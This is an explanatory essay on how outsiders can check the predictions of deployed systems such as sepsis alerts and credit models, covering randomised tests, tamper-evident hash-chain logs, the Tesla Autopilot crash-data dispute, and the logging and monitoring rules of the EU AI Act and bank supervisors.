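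Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the state needed individual predictions. The state could have identified a group of pupils just as suitable for help from facts about schools and districts alone, because dropouts were so concentrated that five schools accounted for 10% of the state's total. If the main problem is that a few known places have too little help, scoring each pupil more accurately won't do much to solve it.

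Randomised trials of other early warning systems for schools have been similarly disappointing. In one trial the researchers cite, the US Department of Education assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt such a system. After a year, those schools had slightly fewer pupils who were often absent, but no fewer suspensions or low grades.

### Finding out what the prediction did

The simplest way to stop predictions from affecting outcomes is to run the system in silent mode, where it makes predictions on live cases and the deployer stores them without showing them to anyone who could act on them. The nine American hospitals that tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model did this, so alerts can't have changed their figures by preventing illness.

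In silent mode, some patients miss alerts that might have helped them. A hospital can justify this while it doesn't know whether the alerts are any good, but it becomes harder to justify the longer a promising test runs. Silent mode also measures patients' risk under the care they already receive. If nurses already watch frail patients closely, those patients will seem safer than they would be without that attention. A bank that runs a credit model silently still sees outcomes only for the applicants its loan officers approve.

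Silent mode can't show what happens once people use the predictions. The radiotherapy model caused harm only when the hospital began acting on its scores. It would have passed a silent test, with perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.60, because everyone would still have received treatment.

Recording what people do after each prediction is much easier, and it doesn't deprive anyone of a warning. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that hospitals could separate out the patients whose doctors had no AI prediction or treated them despite a poor forecast. Their outcomes would be better evidence of what treatment can achieve than the deaths of patients whose doctors withdrew treatment.

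Comparing cases where people acted on a prediction with cases where they didn't can mislead, because people don't choose at random when to act. Suppose a model flags 100 patients. Nurses respond to the alerts for the 60 who look worst, and 12 of them fall ill. They ignore the alerts for the other 40, and 4 of them fall ill. Responding seems to double the risk, from 10% to 20%, even if 24 of the 60 would have fallen ill without the nurses' help. Similarly, a doctor who treats a patient despite a poor forecast may have seen a reason for hope that the model didn't account for.

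A hospital could remove this problem by storing every alert but withholding a randomly chosen share of them from staff. The outcomes of the patients whose alerts were withheld would show how often the predictions come true when nobody responds. Comparing those outcomes with those of the other flagged patients would show what the alerts achieve. Staff would need to know that some alerts were missing, or they might assume that a patient without an alert was safe.

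A bank can do the reverse and lend to a few of the applicants it would normally reject. Suppose it picks 30 of its 300 rejected applicants at random, and 9 of them default. That suggests about 90 of the 300 would have defaulted, which gives a PPV of 30% and a sensitivity of 72%. The bank loses money on nine loans, and nine borrowers end up with debts they can't repay. With such a small sample, the true PPV could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

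Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test of whether a medical model is safe to use. Researchers give randomly chosen doctors or nurses access to the model, then compare their patients with those of colleagues without access. This avoids a problem with withholding individual alerts, where a doctor who learns from the alerts may start treating other patients differently too. It also tests the model together with how people respond to it, which is what a hospital would be adopting.

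Such trials are slow and expensive. Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so these trials need more patients than trials that randomise patients individually. By the time the results arrive, the developer may have released a new version. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital introduces a model is quicker, but other policies may have changed at the same time, or patients' outcomes may already have been improving. The method used in Wisconsin is another cheap alternative, because it needs only a fixed cut-off and a complete log, but it uses very few of the cases.

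### How many cases a test needs

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test that an organisation can run before it has trained a model. The organisation randomly assigns one of two predictions to each case, lets people respond as they normally would, and compares the outcomes of the two groups. Because the predictions are unrelated to the cases, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the predictions. A trained model's predictions wouldn't work, since a competent model puts different kinds of people in each group to begin with.

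For the simplest version of the test, they calculate the number of cases needed in each group as

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] ÷ [2(a − b)²]

Here a and b are the outcome rates in the two groups, and 3.841 is the value a chi-squared test must reach for significance at the usual 5% level. If 10% of borrowers default after a favourable prediction and 15% after an unfavourable one, the formula gives about 336 cases per group. If the rates are 10% and 11%, it gives about 7,200. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so small effects need very large samples.

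Even these numbers are too low for a dependable test. Gower-Winter and Krempl derive their formula by setting the chi-squared value for average results equal to the cut-off. They describe the answer as the minimum needed to detect the effect reliably, but real results vary around the average, and about half will fall below the cut-off. An organisation that tested 336 cases per group would miss a real difference between rates of 10% and 15% about half the time. The conventional four-in-five chance of detecting a difference requires roughly twice as many cases, about 690 per group for the bigger difference and 14,750 for the smaller one.

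Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no dataset made to study the question, so they tried the test on records from a Japanese online clothes shop that showed recommended items in random positions on the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full data for men's clothes, position had a tiny but statistically significant effect on clicks. With samples of 100,000 cases, the test detected this effect only 52% of the time.

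The test can also miss larger effects. If an unfavourable prediction helps some people and harms others equally, the overall rates will be the same and the test will find no effect. If outcomes take years to arrive, so will the test's result. Random predictions are unacceptable in some settings. A hospital, for example, could not tell doctors that a randomly chosen patient was dying. Gower-Winter and Krempl conclude that when effects are subtle and experiments are too costly or unethical, it may be wrong to deploy a model at all unless there is another way to detect its effects.

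Withholding real alerts at random is easier to defend, because nobody receives a false one, and the same formula gives a rough estimate of the harm. Suppose that 20% of flagged patients fall ill without an alert and 10% with one. The hospital needs about 200 flagged patients in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Among the 200 whose alerts it withholds, about 20 will fall ill who would have stayed well with an alert. The hospital could reduce that number by withholding alerts only for patients just above the threshold, who have the lowest risk of those flagged, but the result would then apply only to patients like them.

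## How can outsiders trust a log that the deployer keeps?

Every check described so far assumes that the log is genuine and complete. But the organisation with the most to lose from a bad result usually writes the log, stores it and decides who can see it. A hospital facing a lawsuit over a missed illness could raise the score it recorded for the patient. A vendor hoping to renew a contract could leave out its worst month. Outsiders may also get nothing, as when most police departments gave The Markup no patrol data.

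Computer scientists have good methods for showing that nobody has changed a log since a given moment. These methods help much less when entries were false from the start, when nobody made an entry, or when the deployer withholds entries.

### How a hash chain works

The same data always produce the same hash, the short code described earlier, but changing a single digit produces a completely different one. In practice, nobody can construct two sets of data with the same hash. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 64 characters whether the data are one word or a whole library.

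In a hash chain, each entry's hash is calculated partly from the hash of the entry before it. The table shows three invented entries from a hospital whose system alerts staff at a score of 0.15 or above. The hashes are also invented, and only four characters long.

| Number | Prediction | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March, 14:05, stay 40817, score 0.23 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 3 March, 14:20, stay 40822, score 0.04 | 7c1e | b94a |
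| 3 | 3 March, 14:35, stay 40830, score 0.31 | b94a | 2f60 |

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposed system for controlling what AI agents may do, builds its log this way. For row 2, the software would take the previous hash (7c1e), the number 2 and the prediction, write them out in a fixed format and hash the result. The format has to be fixed because even an extra space would change the hash. To check the log, a verifier starts at row 1, repeats every calculation and reports the first row that doesn't match.

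Suppose the patient in row 2 falls seriously ill the next morning, after a score too low to set off an alert. An employee changes the 0.04 to 0.24, so that the system seems to have given a warning. When the verifier hashes row 2 again, the result is e5d3 instead of the stored b94a. If the employee replaces the stored hash with e5d3 as well, it no longer matches row 3, which still lists b94a as the previous hash. Correcting row 3 changes that row's own hash, so the employee would have to alter every later row too. Deleting row 2 would break the same link and leave a gap in the row numbers.

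### Giving the hash to somebody else

An employee with full control of the log can change a row and recalculate the rest of the chain. A computer can do this quickly, even for millions of rows, and the new chain passes every check because it is valid. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a tool for recording AI-assisted work, acknowledges this weakness, as does *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system that screens AI-assisted genome design for biosecurity risks. The same administrators control BioFirewall's log and the program that checks it, so the chain exposes accidental damage and tampering by people with limited access, but not a rewrite by the administrators. Adding a secret key to the calculation helps only against people who don't have the key.

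The solution is to give the latest hash to an outsider. If the hospital sends 2f60 to a regulator at 15:00 on 3 March, the regulator can ask for the log a year later and check that row 3 still has that hash. The employee's rewritten version would have a different hash there. The regulator should also record the number of entries, since anyone can cut the last rows off a chain and leave a shorter chain that is still valid.

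Lodging a hash protects earlier entries against later changes, but it is evidence that a prediction came before the outcome only if the hash is lodged before the outcome is known. A hospital that lodges one every midnight leaves an employee more than nine hours to alter the 14:20 score. That may be acceptable for a disease that takes weeks to diagnose, but sepsis can begin within two hours of a patient's arrival, so the hospital would need to lodge a hash every few minutes.

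*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists several places to lodge a hash. A timestamping service can return a signed token with the date and time. Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, is an example of a record that anyone can inspect and its keepers can only add to. OpenTimestamps ties hashes to a blockchain, a public record of which many computers hold copies. The paper warns that an add-only log run by the deployer still requires outsiders to trust the deployer. Emailing the hash to the regulator would do instead of using a blockchain, provided the regulator keeps the email and has no reason to help the deployer cheat.

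An outsider such as the ill patient's family may need to check a single entry but have no right to see other patients' records. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another design for AI agents, encrypts the entries and lets the operator disclose them one at a time. It uses a Merkle tree, in which software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash is left to lodge. If the log had 1,000 entries, the hospital could prove that it contained the family's entry by showing that entry and ten hashes from the tree, which reveal nothing useful about anyone else.

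A record that nobody can alter seems to conflict with a patient's right to have data erased. *aiAuthZ* avoids the conflict by calculating each row's hash from a hash of the private content instead of the content itself. The operator can then erase old content and add a row recording the erasure, and the chain still passes the check.

Developers can also use hashes to make predictions in public without revealing them too early. A crime prediction company could publish a hash of the next day's boxes each evening and the boxes themselves a day later. Burglars couldn't use the hash to avoid the police, and the company couldn't move a box after a crime. But the company could publish hashes for ten maps and reveal only the map that did best. To prevent this, the police department could require exactly one hash a day, in one agreed place. The company should commit to the scoring rule at the same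 time.

### False, missing and hand-picked entries

A lodged hash shows that an entry has not changed, but the entry may have been wrong to begin with. *AuditWeave* assumes honest recording. If the hospital's software recorded 0.24 when the nurse's screen showed 0.04, the chain would protect the false figure.

An auditor can test for this by running the model again. The log records the inputs and model version for stay 40817, so the same version should produce 0.23 from the same inputs. The hospital has to keep its old versions and lodge a hash of each one when it goes into use, or it could give the auditor a different model. If somebody falsified the inputs too, the auditor would have to compare them with another source, such as the laboratory's own records. Outcomes also need to be checked against other sources. An insurer's claims or a death register are better evidence than a list of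 illnesses compiled by the hospital whose system is being judged.

Missing entries are harder to find. *Agent Flight Recorder* excludes completeness from its goals, because the recorder can protect only the events that reach it. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the system flagged 100, of whom 20 fell ill. If the hospital's software never recorded 40 of the 80 false alarms, the PPV would appear to be 33% instead of 20%, even though every remaining entry was genuine.

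Sequence numbers can reveal missing predictions if the system assigns each number when it makes the prediction. If the recorder assigns the numbers on arrival, a prediction that never arrives leaves no gap. A dishonest deployer could rig either arrangement, so the auditor also needs a list of cases from outside the log, such as the hospital's admissions. The auditor can pick patients at random from that list and look for their predictions in the log. If 5% of patients are missing from the log, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are missing, the auditor needs a sample of about 300 for the same chance. The hospital must lodge its hash before it learns which patients the auditor has picked, or it could fill in the missing entries.

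A vendor can mislead buyers even with a complete and honest log by showing them only the three best months of the year. The hash proves that those entries are genuine, which may make the selection more convincing. The entry count lodged with the regulator is more useful, because a buyer who receives 3,000 entries and learns that the log has 12,000 can ask for the rest or for a sample of their own choosing.

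All these checks require the deployer to hand something over. When it doesn't, the last resort is usually a court.

### Tesla's missing crash data

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her estate sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022.

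After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally packs its data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can turn the snapshot into a video of what the car detected and what it planned to do. The plaintiffs wanted that video and began asking for the crash data in May 2023.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes what followed. Tesla found the front camera's footage and some diagnostic data, but no snapshot. Tesla said it had searched its servers for two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip, and found neither. It concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, and both sides inspected them that October. The plaintiffs' experts then recovered the whole snapshot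 and evidence that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

A hacker known online as greentheonly found the data, according to *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation by Thadani and Siddiqui. Tesla's servers had confirmed receiving the data soon after the crash, and the car had then marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard. By the hacker's account, Tesla later suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what data it held. The hacker refused and worked from a copy. A forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs explained that switching the computer on could start a software update and put the data at risk.

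The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the file and trying to destroy it. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a Tesla software engineer testified that somebody at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety, and told the jury, "We didn’t think we had it, and we found out we did." In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) says the plaintiffs' experts confirmed that nobody had deleted or corrupted the relevant data.

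Judge Beth Bloom had ruled on the accusation in April 2025, before the trial. She found that Tesla had been negligent, but was not persuaded that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence. She refused to punish Tesla by deciding the case against it, but ordered it to pay what the plaintiffs had spent obtaining and analysing the data.

Once both sides had the snapshot, they drew opposite conclusions from it. The video shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, those distances are equivalent to a little under two seconds and a little over one second before impact. Smith argued that the video proved McGee could have reacted in time if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

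In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, and the company had to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argues that the dispute over the data was irrelevant to whether the car was defective and turned the jury against the company. The dispute plausibly did influence the jury, since three witnesses testified about nothing else, but nobody can tell how much.

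Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, as did business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In a separate Florida lawsuit, a judge ruled that Tesla had deliberately disregarded two 2023 orders to produce records (CleanTechnica, 2025). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* attributes this October 2025 finding of "willful" violations to the trial judge in the Autopilot case, without separating the two lawsuits.

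A hash chain on Tesla's own servers would have done little to help the plaintiffs, who accused the company of hiding the snapshot, not of altering it. They needed proof that Tesla had received it. If the car had sent a hash to a regulator whenever it sent a snapshot to Tesla, the plaintiffs could have shown in 2023 that a file was missing, and Tesla would have had to keep looking or explain the loss. Instead, the proof came from the car, five and a half years after the crash, and only because the police still had the parts. The hacker told the Post that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that the same recovery would be impossible after a crash today.

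Lawsuits are also an unreliable way to open records to the public. Fortune (2025) reports that many similar cases against Tesla were dismissed or settled before trial. This one could have been settled too, but Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million. Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister told the Post that they had earlier turned down a confidential settlement, partly because they wanted people to know how Tesla had behaved.

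### Publishing the log or admitting auditors

Publishing a whole log lets anyone check it, including people the deployer would not have invited. This works for weather forecasts, which contain no personal data, and could work for predictions of where crime will happen if the police released them after each shift.

A hospital can't publish its log this way because, even without names, an entry for a 71-year-old who moved to intensive care on 4 March could identify the patient to a neighbour. Publication can also expose trade secrets, because a competitor with enough inputs and scores could train a model to imitate the original. It can help people game a system too. If a bank published its log, applicants could work out which answers raise a score and give those answers, true or not. Waiting a day solves this problem for a map of crime predictions, but not for a credit model that stays in use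 for years. Banks can overstate the danger, though, because an applicant who pays off a debt to raise the score has also become a safer borrower.

The alternative is to give a few vetted auditors access under a duty of confidentiality. Diakopoulos distinguishes several levels of access. Black-box access, the minimum for auditing a model, lets an auditor submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box access adds the model's internal parameters, source code and training procedure. Auditors may also need information from outside the model, such as the training data. Diakopoulos argues that the level should depend on the auditor's question, weighed against privacy, security and intellectual property.

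An auditor can check a log without seeing the model's source code. The auditor needs the full log, the lodged hashes, an outside list of cases and outcomes, and black-box access to the old versions of the model to rerun a sample. But the hospital may hold the log while the vendor holds the old versions, so the auditor may need permission from both. Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail, described earlier, defines permissions for this kind of outside review.

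When access is confidential, the public must trust the auditor instead of the deployer, which is an improvement only if the auditor is independent. Diakopoulos warns that conflicts of interest can compromise an audit's findings, and that a check by the product's own team is better called an evaluation. An outside firm that the vendor selects and pays also has a conflict, because it may want to be hired again. A regulator could instead choose the firm and bill the vendor.

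For a hospital, a mix of public and restricted access is probably best. It could publish its scoring rule, the number of entries, the lodged hashes and monthly totals of correct and false alerts. Auditors could see the full log, and patients could see their own entries. Outsiders could then compare the totals with the auditors' findings and notice if the number of entries suddenly fell. Small hospitals would have to publish totals for several months combined, because a total of one could identify a patient.

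## Who is required to keep such records, and what follows from a bad one?

The checks described so far mostly depend on a deployer choosing to keep a log, or on a court forcing it to hand one over. Some laws and supervisors' rules make some of this record-keeping mandatory. A rule can require a log without requiring anyone to find out what happened afterwards, or require both without attaching any consequence to a poor result. The table compares three sets of rules on these points.

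| | Log of predictions | Comparison with outcomes | What a poor result triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not named, but hard to avoid | Correction, withdrawal or suspension, if the system breaks the Act or creates a risk |
| US guidance on banks' models | Not specified | Recommended | Nothing automatic |
| Basel rules on banks' trading losses | Required in effect | Required, over 250 days | More capital |

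### Two separate duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its purpose, such as hiring or deciding who gets a loan, or because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as many medical devices.

Under *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The record must help people spot risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. As the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide points out, the article leaves the contents of the record open for nearly all systems. The exception is software that identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Its log must show when each use began and ended, which database it searched, which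 images led to a match, and who verified the result. The log need not show whether the match was right, so a police force could meet all of these requirements and still not know how many people it had stopped because of a wrong match.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and errors record too little even for Article 12, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. A fuller record of how people and the system worked together would help explain an override, such as the doctor's dismissal of the alert for stay 40817, but would not by itself show what happened to the patient.

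*Article 72*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, separately requires the developer of a high-risk system to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the developer to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including accuracy. The article doesn't mention outcomes, but the developer of a sepsis warning system could hardly show that it was still accurate without finding out which patients had sepsis.

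Article 72 gives the developer the duty to monitor the system, but the hospital usually has the outcomes. The article mentions data that deployers "may" provide. *Article 26*, in the same European Commission edition, requires deployers to monitor the system by following the developer's instructions, and to inform the developer "where relevant". Neither article explicitly requires a hospital to find out what happened to its patients and pass the results on. A developer can add that requirement to the instructions or the contract, with a definition of the outcome and a date for sending it, but it can also avoid learning the outcomes by leaving the instructions vague.

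The Act has special rules for police forces and banks. Neither article requires police forces to share sensitive operational data with the developer. A force might try to use that exemption to withhold patrol records, which the Plainfield test needed. Banks satisfy the Act's monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law, so whether they have to check outcomes depends largely on what their financial supervisors demand.

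Deployers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the same minimum for developers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control. The Act doesn't tie the period to the date when the outcome is known, though an authority could reasonably argue that six months doesn't suit the purpose of a credit model whose outcomes take years to appear.

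### When the duties begin

The first of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The rules for listed purposes such as credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned.

The postponement covers the parts of the Act that define high-risk systems and set the requirements for them, including Articles 12, 19 and 26. Article 72 is in a later chapter, which the amending law did not postpone. This probably makes little practical difference, because a developer can't monitor compliance with requirements that don't yet apply.

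Many systems already in use will be exempt for much longer. The Act will apply to a system that was on the market before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one copy was lawfully on sale before those dates, the developer can keep selling the same design without the extra duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, but a private bank could run an unchanged credit model indefinitely. Old designs can stay in use for years. More than 100 organisations were still running the first version of Epic's sepsis model three years after the second appeared. The exemption also gives developers a reason to put off improvements, since a major redesign would bring the system under the Act.

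Companies are also waiting for technical standards that turn Article 12 into engineering instructions. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging by AI systems, had reached its final draft. A separate European standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), had gone out for comment. The European version of ISO/IEC 24970 is planned for publication in June 2027 (iTeh Standards, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*).

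According to VDE, a German engineering association, the European draft will cover the logging needed for monitoring after sale and refers to the international standard for support. The European draft matters more legally, because its drafters want the EU to recognise it under the Act, and the law presumes that a company following a recognised standard complies. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* gives the international standard's scope as the "logging of events in AI systems". An outcome could count as an event, but the published scope doesn't mention outcomes.

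The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring, including a template for a monitoring plan, by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties apply. The original Act let the Commission make a template mandatory for all developers, but the amending law removed that power to give them more flexibility. Developers can therefore choose how to define the outcome and count alerts. Researchers who made those choices differently got AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.47 for the same sepsis model in the same hospital.

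### What a bad result leads to under the Act

A developer that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it under *Article 20* (European Commission edition). If using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must stop using it and tell the developer and the authorities.

The Act sets no minimum PPV or AUROC, so no particular score triggers these serious consequences. Suppose a hospital finds that a warning system's PPV has fallen from 20% to 10%. The developer could call that a breach of the accuracy requirement, a change in the mix of patients, or the result of staff preventing illness. The first explanation obliges the developer to act, and the developer is the first to decide which is right.

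The largest fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. *Chapter XII*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies whichever is higher to large companies and whichever is lower to small ones. The maximum is therefore €60 million for a large company with a turnover of €2 billion and €300,000 for a small one with a turnover of €10 million. The 2026 amendments extended the lower limit to companies that have just outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business.

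This fine covers breaches of the deployer's duties under Article 26, but not breaches of Article 72. National authorities could probably still punish a developer that collected no performance data, either for breaching its general duties or through penalties in national law. The EU's AI Office has a clearer power over most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose AI model. It supervises these systems and can fine their developers for breaching any applicable part of the Act. Giving an authority false or misleading information carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, which should deter deployers from editing a log that an authority has requested.

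### Advice to American banks

Bank supervisors have asked banks to compare predictions with outcomes for much longer. From 2011, American banks followed SR 11-7, guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong or staff misuse it. Three federal agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) retains outcomes analysis, the comparison of a model's outputs with what happened. If a model's errors repeatedly exceed the bank's own limits, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it. The guidance also covers models that a bank buys, even when the seller won't reveal the code. It recommends "effective challenge", which is criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing to get the model changed. This arrangement is close to Bovens's forum, but it operates inside the bank.

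The guidance is advice, however, and it states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still step in if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or act unsafely. A bank that never compared its credit scores with its defaults would be ignoring the guidance, but a supervisor would need another reason to object.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. In the earlier example of a bank whose chatbot recommended an unsuitable mortgage, the guidance would cover the credit model behind the loan but not the chatbot. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents the agencies withdrew, including a 1997 guide for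 examining credit-scoring models.

Canada has moved in the other direction on scope. Its federal bank supervisor published the final version of its model risk guideline, E-23, in September 2025. The guideline explicitly covers AI models and takes effect in May 2027.

### The Basel backtest

The international rules on trading losses are much stricter. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes standards that countries put into their own rules. Under these standards, a large bank may use its own model to calculate how much capital it needs against trading losses, but the supervisor checks the model's forecasts against the bank's results.

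Each day, the model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. If Tuesday's forecast is $10 million, a loss of $12 million makes Tuesday an exception, while a loss of $4 million or a profit does not. Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, a correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

The supervisor counts the exceptions and looks up the total in a table that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes with the Basel standards.

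| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

The bank multiplies its own estimate of its trading risk by the number in the last column. Leaving aside the other parts of the calculation, a bank with an estimate of $100 million must hold $150 million of capital in the green zone, $170 million after five exceptions and $200 million after ten. (Older descriptions of the test call the middle zone yellow and give multipliers from 3 to 4, because the standards then measured risk differently.)

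The limit of ten exceptions is four times the expected number to allow for chance. The next table shows how often a model would fall in each zone, assuming that an exception on one day doesn't make another more likely.

| Days on which losses really exceed the forecast | Expected exceptions | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as the model claims | 2.5 | 89% | 11% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 5 | 44% | 53% | 3% |
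| 3% | 7.5 | 13% | 65% | 22% |

About one correct model in nine ends up in the amber zone through bad luck alone, so SAMA's *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, the Saudi central bank's version of the rules, encourages a bank in that zone to present more information about its model before the supervisor acts. Only about one correct model in 4,000 reaches the red zone, so bad luck is not a believable explanation there.

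The main weakness, shown in the second row, is that a model whose forecasts fail twice as often as they should still has a 44% chance of a green result. A year of data therefore isn't enough to catch a moderately bad model reliably. The count also ignores the size of the losses. If a bank forecasts a loss of $10 million, an actual loss of $11 million and one of $500 million each count as one exception.

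Even so, this is the only one of the three rules that sets in advance how to score the forecasts, how many to count and what happens at each score. The bank can't pick its best months or redefine a loss after seeing the results. It also can't gain much by skewing the forecasts. Lower forecasts reduce the capital it must hold but produce more exceptions, while higher forecasts avoid exceptions but require it to hold more capital every day.

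The test suits trading because a bank knows its profit or loss within a day and has to work it out for its accounts anyway. A hospital could copy parts of the test in a contract. Suppose a vendor promises a PPV of 20%, and the hospital agrees to pay the full fee if at least 30 of the first 200 alerts are correct. A system with a true PPV of 20% would average 40 correct alerts and fall short of 30 only about 3% of the time. The hospital would have to count those alerts in silent mode. Otherwise, if staff acted on the warnings and prevented half of the illnesses, those alerts would count as incorrect and the vendor would lose part of its fee.

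### Medical devices and an AI that prescribes

US rules require medical device manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These reports cover the worst individual failures and, like the incident records in an audit trail, can't be used to calculate a PPV.

In 2025 the FDA began to consider moving closer to routine checks of how AI devices perform. In January, a draft guidance advised developers to explain, when they apply to sell a device, how they will monitor its performance in use. In September, the agency asked the public how to measure performance in real clinics, where to find the data, and what should trigger a closer look. A rule would have to answer these questions, but neither the draft guidance nor the request for comments obliges a hospital or developer to record outcomes.

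A rule could instead require physicians to review a system's work. Suppose a state lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of skin treatments and only if physicians check its work in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, a physician reviews prescriptions after they take effect. From then on, physicians check a weekly sample.

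These reviews measure whether a physician agrees with the AI, not whether the treatment works. Acne treatments usually take weeks or months to show results, so a physician who reviews a prescription on the day can't know whether the patient's skin will clear or become badly irritated. If the AI and the physician are wrong about a cream in the same way, the reviews will show agreement every time. Physicians who see the AI's choice first may also approve treatments they would not have chosen themselves.

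Checking whether physicians agree with the system's prescriptions is still a sensible way to start, because it can stop a dangerous prescription before the patient uses it, which no record of outcomes can do. But even if physicians approved all of the first 100 prescriptions, the true share they would reject could still be as high as 3%. After 500 approvals in a row, that upper limit drops to about 0.6%. To learn about results as well, the developer could message every patient after three months, ask whether the acne had improved and whether they had stopped the treatment, and record those who didn't reply as unknown.

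### Is it worth the cost?

The EU's lawmakers said they delayed the requirements because standards were late, many countries had not yet set up authorities to enforce the rules, and the burden on companies was turning out heavier than expected. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have the standards before the requirements applied. A firm that built its logging in 2026 might have had to rebuild it a year later to match the published standard.

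Small firms have a stronger case for lighter rules than large ones, because many compliance costs don't shrink with the business. The law amending the EU AI Act lets small and medium-sized developers follow a simplified version of the Act's quality-management rules. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that some teams at small deployers offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight, when they would need a named reviewer and a record of what that person does if the system goes wrong. It also lists missing proof of monitoring and log retention among the usual gaps.

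A small deployer may also learn little from its own outcomes. If a clinic gets 30 alerts a year and six are correct, the PPV is 20%, but the true figure could be from about 10% to 37%. Fifty such clinics together would have 1,500 alerts, enough to narrow the range to roughly 18% to 22% if the system performs equally well in all of them. This is a good reason to make the developer pool and analyse the data, as Article 72 does, and to ask the clinic only to record outcomes and send them in.

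The case against delay is strongest for logs, because a company can write a risk assessment late but can't go back and record what its system predicted in 2026. A bank that starts logging in December 2027 and needs three years to see which borrowers default will have its first full results at the end of 2030. It would have had them in August 2029 if the original date had held. In the meantime, the bank will have made many more loans with a model that nobody outside it has been able to check.

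The amending law's stated aim, in its preamble, is to ease compliance "without reducing the level of protection". That is hard to accept for people assessed by high-risk systems before the new dates, or by exempt systems afterwards. The missing standards justify postponing the more elaborate duties, such as formal assessments before sale. They are a weaker reason to postpone basic logging, because a company doesn't need an international standard to store a case number, a time, a version and a score. Lawmakers could have kept the original date for basic logs and exempted the smallest firms.

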